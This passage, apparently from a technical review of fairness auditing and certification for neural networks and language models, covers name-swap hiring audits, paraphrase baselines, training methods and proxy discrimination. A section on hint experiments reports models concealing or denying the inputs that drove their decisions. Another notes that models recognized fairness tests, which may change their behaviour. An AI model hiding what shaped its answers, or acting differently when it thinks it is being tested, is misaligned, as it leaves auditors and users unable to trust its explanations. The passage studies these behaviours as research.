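The certified property is also weaker than independence, because two responses can differ and still count as unbiased. Some models passed by refusing to answer. The detector for the gender prompts matched human judgments of bias in only 76% of cases, and the binomial interval doesn't account for the detector's mistakes.

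### Audits that swap names

Hiring audits usually ask for a yes-or-no decision, so they don't need a bias detector. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

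An average gap of zero is a much weaker condition than independence, because changes in opposite directions cancel. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.1%. A model that favoured each group in 600 pairs would have no gap, even though the name would change the decision in 5% of pairs. Among the newer models, decisions differed in 547 to 3,643 pairs (2.3% to 15.2%), so even the four models without a significant gap gave different answers in at least 2.3% of pairs. Some of these differences may be random, and repeated runs of identical prompts would show how many.

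Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant average effects in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for multiple tests. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, using 12 profiles in each domain and 40 pairs of first and last names. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

A null result can mean that a test is too weak, so Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether they could rule out effects as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, they ruled out effects above 0.084 points, just under the published effect of 0.090. In a larger set of hiring rankings, they ruled out penalties above 0.052 positions, compared with a published penalty of 0.067. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. When they added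 artificial disparities to the triage rankings, their analysis estimated an effect of 0.50 positions as 0.48 but couldn't distinguish an effect of 0.10 from zero.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings at least as much as their names did. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect. When applications were identical except for race or a hobby, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on groups whose qualifications also varied.

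Audits of the same model can disagree for similar reasons. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reviews four audits of a decision model called Jev, some of which included related models. One found that swapping pronouns shifted decisions by 1% to 18%, and another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios. The second audit attributed its null result to the model's tendency to choose the first option and its frequent "don't know" answers. When another study removed the option to abstain, confident stereotyped answers replaced the abstentions. The second audit's sample was also small. Even if no decisions had changed in the 150 scenarios, the affected share could still have been as high as about 2%.

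Added context can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap between Black and White names in a simple résumé test with instructions against bias. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. For Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. For three leading commercial models, asking for written reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Finding no gap with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that there will be none with the prompt an employer uses.

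Results also vary across countries and attributes. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which swapping names associated with gender, caste and region in Indian interview transcripts had no significant effect, and another in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

Free-text answers are harder to compare because someone has to judge whether a difference amounts to bias. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared answers to questions that differed in patients' identities and found bias in 26% of cases, but the rate differed significantly between graders.

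### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Changing "he" to "she" also changes the wording, and almost any change in wording can change a language model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time.

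A reanalysis of an earlier study of triage advice compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of tokens. Matching the amount of change was important because, on one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%. Only five of 120 tests were significant, all for adding colourful language and none for gender. The study had just 100 patient descriptions, so it could easily have missed small effects. Paraphrases can also alter a text's meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter than it should be.

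If changing the gender in a prompt changes the answer more often than repeated sampling does, the model depends on the words that state the gender, regardless of how it reacts to paraphrases. A paraphrase baseline, which measures how often other rewordings change the answer, shows whether the model is especially sensitive to gender. If a hospital's model reacts to any rewording, it has a reliability problem that removing gender from the prompts won't fix.

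The same method did find a gender effect in short biographies. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse, and measured the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "professor" and "nurse". Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, enough to move a probability of 50% to 38%. Most biographies were far from the boundary between the two answers, so the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. An audit that only counts changed answers would almost miss this effect on the log-odds.

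### Irrelevant details in reasoning problems

In a mathematics problem, it is clear which details a model should ignore. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes GSM-IC, a 2023 test that added irrelevant sentences to school-level problems and significantly reduced the accuracy of the leading models of the time. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) builds each problem from a graph of quantities, so testers can add quantities that provably don't affect the answer and check automatically which reasoning steps go wrong.

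*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of an irrelevant number from that of the clause around it. For example, a problem that asks how many pencils Mia has might be changed to add that 3 of them are shorter than the rest. A matched control puts the same 3 in a clause that doesn't suggest a calculation, such as a remark about page 3 of a notebook. Clauses that seemed to belong to the problem lowered accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, whether the model answered directly or wrote out its reasoning. Controls like the notebook remark lowered it by 6.7 points when the model answered directly and by 5.2 when it wrote out its reasoning. Filler without digits had no detectable effect.

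Accuracy can understate how much the output depends on a feature, as it does in permutation importance. If a distracting clause turns one wrong answer into another, accuracy stays the same even though the output has changed.

### Whether a model admits using a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reliably shows what information the model used, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

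In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned using them in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint. The share was 79.4% when the hint was an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorization, but 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before.

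These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the criteria for an acknowledgment were broader. Across all models, one automated judge found acknowledgments in 69.7% of the cases and another procedure found them in 82.6%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so users who see only the final answer see far fewer of them.

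Where a model finds information can also affect whether it discloses using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, such as political views. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state that they had decided to tailor it if the cue came from a software tool instead of the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to state this if they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. A résumé is closer to this last case because a name only suggests an applicant's race or sex.

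In hiring and loan experiments, too, the model's reasoning often omitted the feature that changed its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the same model's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

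*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that mentioning the hint doesn't prove it had any influence. For example, a hint might lead a model to an argument that the model then reports accurately. This defends written reasoning as an explanation, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether the model used an input.

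Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is therefore only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint affected an answer. If the model's reasoning reports such influence in 25% of the cases where it occurs, and never where it doesn't, then finding no report lowers that chance only to 43%.

A model's explicit denial that it used a feature isn't reliable either. In the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied, Grok 4.1 Fast's outputs mentioned applicants' demographic details and described them as irrelevant, but its approval rate was 2.1 points higher for women.

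## Experiments on training a network to ignore an input

A lender that finds that its network uses applicants' sex can try to remove the dependence. Some methods produce a network that ignores sex by construction. Others only make the dependence smaller or less likely, so someone still has to check the network.

### Deleting the feature or fixing its value

If a program always sets x_j to a constant before it calls the network, the combined model ignores x_j exactly, on every domain and for any weights, as it would if the column were deleted. An auditor only has to confirm that the deployed program does this.

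Making a network ignore an input can lower its accuracy, especially without retraining. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that either part of an input helped to predict its label. A network trained on both parts was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the four iris features from the test data.

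A lender that wants to use age only for applicants aged 62 or over can't delete the age input, but it can replace age with max(age, 61) before the network. Everyone from 18 to 61 is then entered as 61, so the network ignores age in that range by construction and can still use it for older applicants.

Removing an irrelevant feature is harder with images, where its position varies. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of skin photographs in which half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch. Painting every patch grey hides its colour, but the grey patch still reveals that the image is non-cancerous. Ross and colleagues chose to discourage the use of irrelevant features instead of removing them, partly because people's markings of what is irrelevant may be imprecise.

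### Randomizing or duplicating the training data

A lender can also keep the sex input but replace its values in the training data with coin tosses. The input then carries no information about repayment, so using it won't improve predictions on new data. But a finite sample contains chance correlations, so training can still give the input some weight. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples, where the coin toss is coded −1 or 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted weight on the coin toss will typically be about 0.03 away from zero.

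Duplication works better for linear models. If each applicant appears once as a man and once as a woman, with the same outcome, reversing the sign of the weight on sex doesn't change the total loss. If the loss is convex, as with squared error, averaging the two equally good solutions gives one that is at least as good and has a weight of zero on sex, so zero is optimal. This argument fails for networks with hidden layers because their loss isn't convex. In Libra's experiments with balanced data, age still changed decisions for about 7% of inputs in the typical network.

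Adding noise to a feature is weaker than replacing it, because the original value still shows through. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with D irrelevant features that all equal the outcome y in training, and one relevant feature that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the fitted weights are

1/(D + K) on each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) on the relevant one.

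With K = 10 and D = 90, the irrelevant features have 90% of the total weight. Each one is noisy, but their average predicts y very well.

### Penalizing the gradient

Ross and colleagues instead penalize the network's slope in the irrelevant features. For a single feature x_j, training minimizes

loss + λ·(sum over the training examples of (∂F/∂x_j)²),

plus ordinary weight decay, where F is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted class probabilities. The program can compute this derivative exactly, so it needs no invented inputs. A person can also mark different features as irrelevant for different examples.

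In a linear model, the derivative of the score with respect to feature j is w_j everywhere, so penalizing its square is weight decay on that one weight. If the loss is (w_j − 0.5)² and the penalty is λw_j², the best weight is 0.5/(1 + λ). With λ = 1,000, that is about 0.0005, which is small but not zero.

In a nonlinear model, the penalty controls the slope only at the training examples. If x2 is sex, coded 0 or 1, the earlier score ReLU(x2 − 0.4) − ReLU(x2 − 0.6) has zero slope at both values but is higher for the sex coded 1. The penalty is therefore zero for any λ, and if sex predicts the outcome, learning such a step lowers the prediction loss.

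Smoothness limits the problem. If the slope can change by at most L per unit of x_j, the score can change by at most Lg²/4 between two points of zero slope a distance g apart. A ReLU network has no such limit because its slope jumps, although weight decay penalizes steep steps.

The choice of F creates another gap. With two classes, if p is the predicted probability of one class and s is its log-odds, then

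∂F/∂x_j = (1 − 2p)·∂s/∂x_j.

At p = 0.5 this is zero whatever the slope of s. The penalty is therefore weakest for applicants near the threshold.

The method still worked well in the original tests. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With a penalty on the squares' pixels, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same design reaches on plain digits. On the iris and tumour data, the penalized network was about equally accurate with and without the iris features, but as with permutation importance, equal accuracy doesn't prove that the network's output is independent of those features.

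In a two-dimensional example from Heo and colleagues, the penalized network's decision boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant axis near every training point but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also prove that in a Gaussian process, a type of smooth statistical model, zero slopes at the training points leave some dependence on the irrelevant input, which shrinks only as the whole model becomes smoother. Smoothing the whole model can also stop it from learning what it should.

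### Putting a verifier's bounds into the loss

Certified training uses bounds on the network's output in the loss it minimizes. For each example, the program replaces x_j with its whole range, keeps the other features fixed, and uses interval analysis to compute lower and upper bounds on the score. It can then penalize the gap between the bounds, or compute the loss from whichever bound is worse for the correct label.

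For a linear score, the gap is |w_j| times the feature's range. Penalizing the gap acts as an L1 penalty on w_j, so training can make the weight exactly zero, which a penalty on the squared slope can't do. In a network with one hidden layer, the gap is zero only if every unit that affects the score has a zero weight on x_j or stays off throughout the range. Certified training therefore pushes the column of weights on x_j towards zero, as the group lasso does. It also penalizes some networks that already ignore the feature, such as the running example, because interval bounds don't capture how the feature's effects cancel.

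Heo and colleagues used the second version, which makes the worst-case label correct but can let the score vary. They compared it with a search for the most harmful change to the irrelevant part, with random noise, and with the gradient penalty. In one dataset, half of each image is a digit and the other half is a decoy whose colour reveals the label in training but indicates a wrong label in testing. The other datasets are the skin images and photographs of plant leaves, where the background is irrelevant. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing group of images in each dataset.

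| Training method | Digits with decoys | Leaves | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Search for worst change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Combining the gradient penalty with interval training may have produced the jump to 95% on the digits because it reduced the main problem with each method. The gradient penalty made the slopes in the decoy very small, with a median of 0.0023, but flattened the slopes in the digit too. Interval training kept the network sensitive to the digit but left a median slope of 6.7 in the decoy. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for small networks, with fewer than four layers, because the bounds become too loose in larger ones.

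*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) penalizes the gradient over a region around each training example instead of at the example alone. It estimates the worst gradient in the region by sampling or by a directed search, or bounds it with interval analysis. In the paper's own runs, the interval version reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.7% on digits with decoys and 82.3% on leaves, compared with 88.1% and 76.0% for the best earlier combination. On the skin images, sampling had the highest average, 78.2%.

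Besides these accuracy results, Ghitu and colleagues computed certified bounds on how much the gradient in the irrelevant part can vary. On the digits, the average width of these bounds fell from about 500 with ordinary training to 0.93. A width of zero would show only that the gradient is constant, not that the network ignores that part. A linear score with a weight of 5 on a feature has a constant gradient but still depends on the feature. The penalties they describe for all three versions have the same flaw, because they measure the change in the gradient rather than its size. The interval calculation also bounds the gradient itself, and those bounds would support a certificate around each training example.

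### CertiFair: a penalty over the whole domain

A certificate around each training example can miss failures elsewhere. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, trained income networks with a local penalty and then checked them with an exact verifier. One network passed around 100% of the training examples, but the verifier could certify only 66% of the full domain. (In this test, two people also counted as similar if their numerical features differed slightly.)

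Their alternative is a global penalty. Training minimizes an upper bound on |f(x) − f(x′)| over the domain, computed by joining two copies of the network as in the two-copy check. After training, a verifier runs the two-copy check separately for each combination of categorical features. The certified share is the percentage of combinations without a counterexample. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. The table gives results when only the protected attribute may differ.

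| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, global penalty | Certified, ordinary | Certified, global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

The training makes most of the domain certifiable, and all of it for COMPAS, but lowers accuracy by about three points. The local penalty did better on the law school data, with 86.5% certified and 86.7% accuracy. The slowest training run took less than 20 minutes, while an earlier method that solved a mixed-integer program during training needed nine hours for a network with 100 hidden units.

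These certificates come from the verifier that runs afterwards. Khedr and Shoukry also prove that a network whose global bound reaches zero must have the property, but that result is nearly vacuous. To make the bound computable, they drop the condition that x and x′ must be similar. The bound then covers every pair of people in the domain, so it can be zero only if everyone gets the same score.

The penalty therefore pushes the network towards a constant output, and a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. On German Credit, where the numerical features could again differ slightly, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the certified share from 95% to 100% but cut accuracy from 73.0% to 66.3%. A bound that forced the two copies to share their unprotected features would avoid this effect.

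### Starting from a network that already ignores the feature

Zhang and Sun try to make verification after training unnecessary. They begin with a network whose weights are so close to zero that Fairify can certify its decisions on the full domain, which took between 2 and 38 minutes for six datasets. During training, they apply randomized response, a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. With k possible values of the protected attribute, the program shows the network the true value with probability

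e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1),

and otherwise one of the other values at random. For two sexes, γ = 0 amounts to a coin toss, and γ = 1 shows the true sex 73% of the time.

Their theorem concerns one training step. Let g(x) = f(x, s1) − f(x, s2) be the difference between the scores of two people who differ only in the protected attribute. The argument assumes that:

- g is zero for every x before the step.
- For each weight, the derivative of the score is either the same for all values of the attribute or averages to zero over the randomized values.
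- The step is small enough for a linear approximation, and the variance of the hidden units' values tends to zero.

A weight of the first kind changes both scores equally, so g stays at zero to first order. A weight of the second kind has an expected change of zero. Zhang and Sun conclude that the updated network is "expected to be" fair. They then state in a separate proposition that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair.

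A network with one hidden unit shows that the proposition doesn't follow. Let the score be v·ReLU(w·s + 1), where s is −1 or 1, and start with v = 0.5 and w = 0, so that both sexes score 0.5. The derivative of the score with respect to w is 0.5·s, which averages to zero only if s is a fair coin toss, so γ must be 0. Now take a batch of 64 examples, the size used in the experiments, and suppose the loss has the same derivative with respect to the score for each example. Their effects on w cancel only if s is 1 for exactly 32 of them, which happens about 10% of the time. With a split of 36 to 28 and a learning rate of 0.01, w moves by about 0.0006, and the two sexes' scores then differ by about as much.

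The average over all possible coin tosses is still zero, but a lender deploys one network trained with one series of tosses. Zhang and Sun use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the chance of a large step. If a weight's update has variance σ² per example, the chance that the update exceeds τ is at most σ²/(δτ²) for a batch of size δ. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.01, getting this bound down to 5% takes a batch of 200,000. This is still an approximate claim about one step, and small errors can accumulate over thousands of steps.

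The first assumption is not fully established either, because Fairify certifies that the initial network's decisions ignore the attribute, whereas the theorem requires equal scores. Also, γ is chosen before training, but the derivatives it must balance change with the weights.

So the guarantee does not cover the final network, and the evidence for that network comes from tests. In nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, changing the attribute never changed a decision for anyone in the test data. With ordinary training, between 25.6% and 96.8% of decisions stayed the same. Finding no changes in the 6,512 Adult Census test records puts the affected share below about 0.05%, but with only 200 records for German Credit, the upper limit is 1.5%.

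Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.2%. The largest drop was on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%. On German Credit, neither this method nor ordinary training beat the near-constant initial network, which already scored 75.6%. Training for 100 passes over Adult Census took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a network trained without the attribute. If γ is 0, training never uses anyone's real sex, so deleting the input would lose no information and make the guarantee exact. If γ is larger, the randomized value can still help predict the outcome, so the network may learn to use it.

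### Reward models that should disregard length

An unwanted feature can't simply be deleted from the input when it is a property of a text, such as its length. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which developers use to train a language model. Many reward models give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, so the language models trained on them learn to pad their answers. Length isn't stored in a separate column that a program could remove, and the program can't hide it without hiding the answer.

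*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data. It takes two answers to one question, places them under an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, the model learns not to reward bullet points alone. Like duplicated records, the ties encourage the model to ignore a feature but don't guarantee that it will do so on other pairs.

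Other methods estimate the effect of length and remove it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve relating length to reward, and reports a smaller difference in length between the answers the corrected model prefers and those it rejects. *CoLD* (2025) subtracts an estimated length effect from the scores of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends the idea to format, measured by counts of paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks.

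Subtracting the fitted trend can overcorrect if longer answers really are better on average. Suppose a reward model measures only quality, and quality rises on average by one point per 100 words. Padding an answer with 100 useless words would then lower its corrected reward by one point, so the corrected reward would depend on length although the original did not.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found overcorrection in practice in *One Bias After Another*. They compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones in a concise version (171 words on average) and a wordy version (477 words). An older reward model favoured wordy answers. Several leading models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized wordiness and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

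Their repair needs no retraining. They average the model's last hidden layer over the wordy correct answers and over the concise ones, and let p be the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. Each hidden vector h then becomes

h − (p·h)p,

which removes its component along p. If the reward is a linear function of h, the average gap between the wordy and concise answers used to find p becomes exactly zero. Individual pairs can still have gaps that cancel, and nothing is guaranteed for other texts.

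On a separate benchmark, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model. For one of the overcorrected models it rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as one would expect from removing a penalty on length. Fein and colleagues had each of five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. The average size of the correlation among answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on the separate benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

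A near-zero correlation between reward and length is a much weaker condition than independence, since a reward that rises with length up to a point and then falls can also meet it. Fein and colleagues want length to have no effect on the reward when answers are equally correct, but they still allow a reward model to score a longer answer higher because it contains more of what the user asked for.

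The same repair failed for agreement with the user. When a question came with a user's wrong suggestion, the five reward models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had picked the right one without the suggestion. Removing a single direction reduced this only with side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

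## When other inputs carry the same information

All the certificates described so far hold the other inputs fixed while x_j changes, so they can't detect a proxy for x_j. Suppose a lender sets every weight on the sex input to zero but keeps a customer code that is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman. The network then ignores the sex input on every box, yet its decisions can depend entirely on the applicant's sex.

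Ordinary training can produce weaker versions of this without anyone intending it. For a linear model, one can calculate the size of the effect.

### How dropping a feature changes the other weights

Let g be the forbidden feature and z a permitted one, and suppose the best prediction of the outcome y is a·g + b·z plus a constant, with an error that is uncorrelated with both. If a lender drops g and fits a line to z alone, the weight on z is cov(y, z)/var(z). Substituting the formula for y gives

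b + a·cov(g, z)/var(z).

The second term is the proxy effect. It is zero only if g doesn't help to predict the outcome (a = 0) or g and z are uncorrelated. If z predicts the outcome only through its correlation with g, then b = 0 and the entire weight on z is a proxy effect.

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article, illustrates this with invented data on 100 defendants, half of them Black and half white. The model predicts the risk that a defendant will miss a court date:

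risk = 0.038 + 0.330·Black + 0.541·record,

where "Black" and "record" (a prior criminal record) are each 0 or 1. The article's averages imply that about 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a record. The covariance is then 0.125 and the variance of "record" is 0.2475, so dropping race should raise the weight on a record to 0.541 + 0.330 × 0.125/0.2475, or about 0.71. The article reports 0.707.

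To remedy this, Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, estimate the model with the forbidden feature included, then replace each person's value for that feature with the population average when making predictions. In the example, everyone gets Black = 0.5, and the predicted risk becomes 0.203 + 0.541·record.

| Model | Weight on race | Weight on record | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black |
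|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 0.330 | 0.541 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Race dropped | 0 | 0.707 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Race averaged out | 0 | 0.541 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The last two models both ignore race exactly. An auditor could not tell from their weights alone which one contains a proxy effect, and would also need data on the defendants' race.

Averaging out race still leaves a gap of 27 percentage points, because more of the Black defendants have a record. According to the article, this difference could reflect discriminatory policing, which averaging out race does not correct.

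### Averaging out a feature in a nonlinear model

Let μ(x, g) be the expected outcome for someone with permitted features x and forbidden feature g. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, explain that the best prediction without g is

μ(x) = the sum over g of μ(x, g)·P(g | x).

The model therefore weights each group's expected cost by the probability that a customer with features x belongs to that group. This inference follows from fitting the data well, so nobody has to program it.

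The remedy replaces P(g | x) with a distribution P*(g) that is the same for every customer. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), P*(g) is usually each group's share of all customers. Suppose men cost an insurer 500 a year and women 300, whatever car they drive. Men make up 90% of the drivers of one car and 10% of the drivers of another. A model that doesn't use sex as an input gives a price of 480 for the first car and 320 for the second. Averaging the costs for men and women with equal weights gives 400 for both cars.

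The result depends on the choice of P*. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* also proposes estimating the model on white defendants only and applying it to everyone. In the paper's example, this gives a record a weight of 0.666 and lowers the average risk for Black defendants to 0.53.

Either version requires data on g for the people in the training set, with enough variation to separate the effects of g and x. If no woman in the data drives a certain car, the insurer has to extrapolate the cost of insuring a woman who drives it. If z determines g exactly, as the customer code does, the insurer can't separate a from b at all.

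### How strong proxies are

Weak clues can combine into a strong one. Suppose 10% of a population belongs to some group, an applicant's surname is four times as common inside the group as outside it, and members are five times as likely as non-members to live in the applicant's area. The surname alone raises the probability of membership to 31%, and the address alone to 36%. Together they raise it to 69%, if surnames and addresses are unrelated both inside and outside the group. Statisticians combine surnames and addresses in this way to estimate race when records omit it, the situation studied in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025).

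In the criminal justice data used in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, every commonly used input was highly correlated with race. Excluding them all would leave almost nothing to predict with.

Medical images can also reveal race, although radiologists had widely assumed that they don't. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest x-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

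The researchers tried to find out what the networks relied on to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They could still predict race from images filtered until no anatomy was visible, and did better than chance at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels. A hospital therefore can't remove the information by painting over part of the image.

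A later study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks predicted race less accurately and that the predictions carried over poorly to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race indirectly, by predicting known characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples. This conflicts with the weak results for such characteristics on x-rays, so the mechanism for x-rays remains unclear. For an auditor, the image is a proxy for race whether networks predict race directly or indirectly. But Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their high AUCs show only that the information is available, not that a diagnostic network uses it.

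### Requiring the output to be independent of the feature

One stronger requirement, called statistical parity, is that the output be statistically independent of g, meaning that the scores have the same distribution in every group. Checking it requires the joint distribution of g and the inputs, which the weights don't contain.

The same model can therefore pass at one company and fail at another. Lindholm and colleagues give an example with two permitted features, X1 and X2, and a protected one, D. Expected claims equal X1, and D adds no information once X1 and X2 are known. A price of X1, which seems uncontroversial, violates statistical parity if X1 has a correlation of 0.1 with D among an insurer's customers, but satisfies it at another insurer where the correlation is zero.

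Lindholm and colleagues go too far in concluding that the first insurer would have to charge everyone the same. In their example, X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with D, and the price 0.9·X1 − 0.1·X2 has zero covariance with D because 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 cancel. All three variables are jointly normal, so this price is independent of D. Still, it is hard to defend to a customer, because X2 has no effect on expected claims and is used only because it predicts D.

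### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Lindholm and colleagues credit to Kusner and others, requires that the model's output for a person would have been the same if their g had been different. Unlike the two-copy check, it lets other features change if g influences them. To check this, one infers the person's background characteristics from the data, then changes g, recomputes everything that g affects, and runs the model again.

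Suppose z = 0.5·g + u, where u is a background characteristic that g does not affect. A score equal to z ignores g, but it is not counterfactually fair because changing g from 0 to 1 raises z by 0.5. The score z − 0.5·g equals u, so it is counterfactually fair even though it uses g directly. A model can therefore ignore an input without being counterfactually fair, and vice versa.

The verdict depends on a causal model. If g and z are correlated only because some third factor influences both, changing g does not change z. In that case, the score z passes and the score z − 0.5·g fails. Both causal models can fit the same data, so we cannot determine which verdict is right by examining the network's weights or collecting a larger dataset.

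### Proxy use inside a program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies in a model's intermediate steps. In their definition, a program has proxy use of g if some part of its computation meets two conditions:

- The part's result is strongly associated with g. The measure of association is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other.
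- The part influences the output. The measure of influence is how often the output changes if the part's result for one random person replaces its result for another.

The association must hold in both directions because a model's inputs taken together usually predict g, so a one-way condition would rule out most models. For example, suppose a bank lends only in two ZIP codes, one mostly white and one mostly Black. An applicant's ZIP code predicts race, but whether it is one of those two does not.

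The definition can detect proxies that a comparison of groups would miss. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its use of race by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to accept them. In a simple version, the bank approves applicants from white areas who express high interest in a loan and applicants from Black areas who express low interest. If half of each group expresses high interest, the bank approves half of each group, and its decision is statistically independent of race. But the program contains a step that determines whether the area is Black, and changing the result of that step reverses every decision.

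Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four natural conditions:

1. A model that directly depends on g has proxy use.
2. This remains true if one replaces g with a calculation that predicts it perfectly.
3. Adding an input that has no effect never matters.
4. A model whose inputs are all independent of g has no proxy use.

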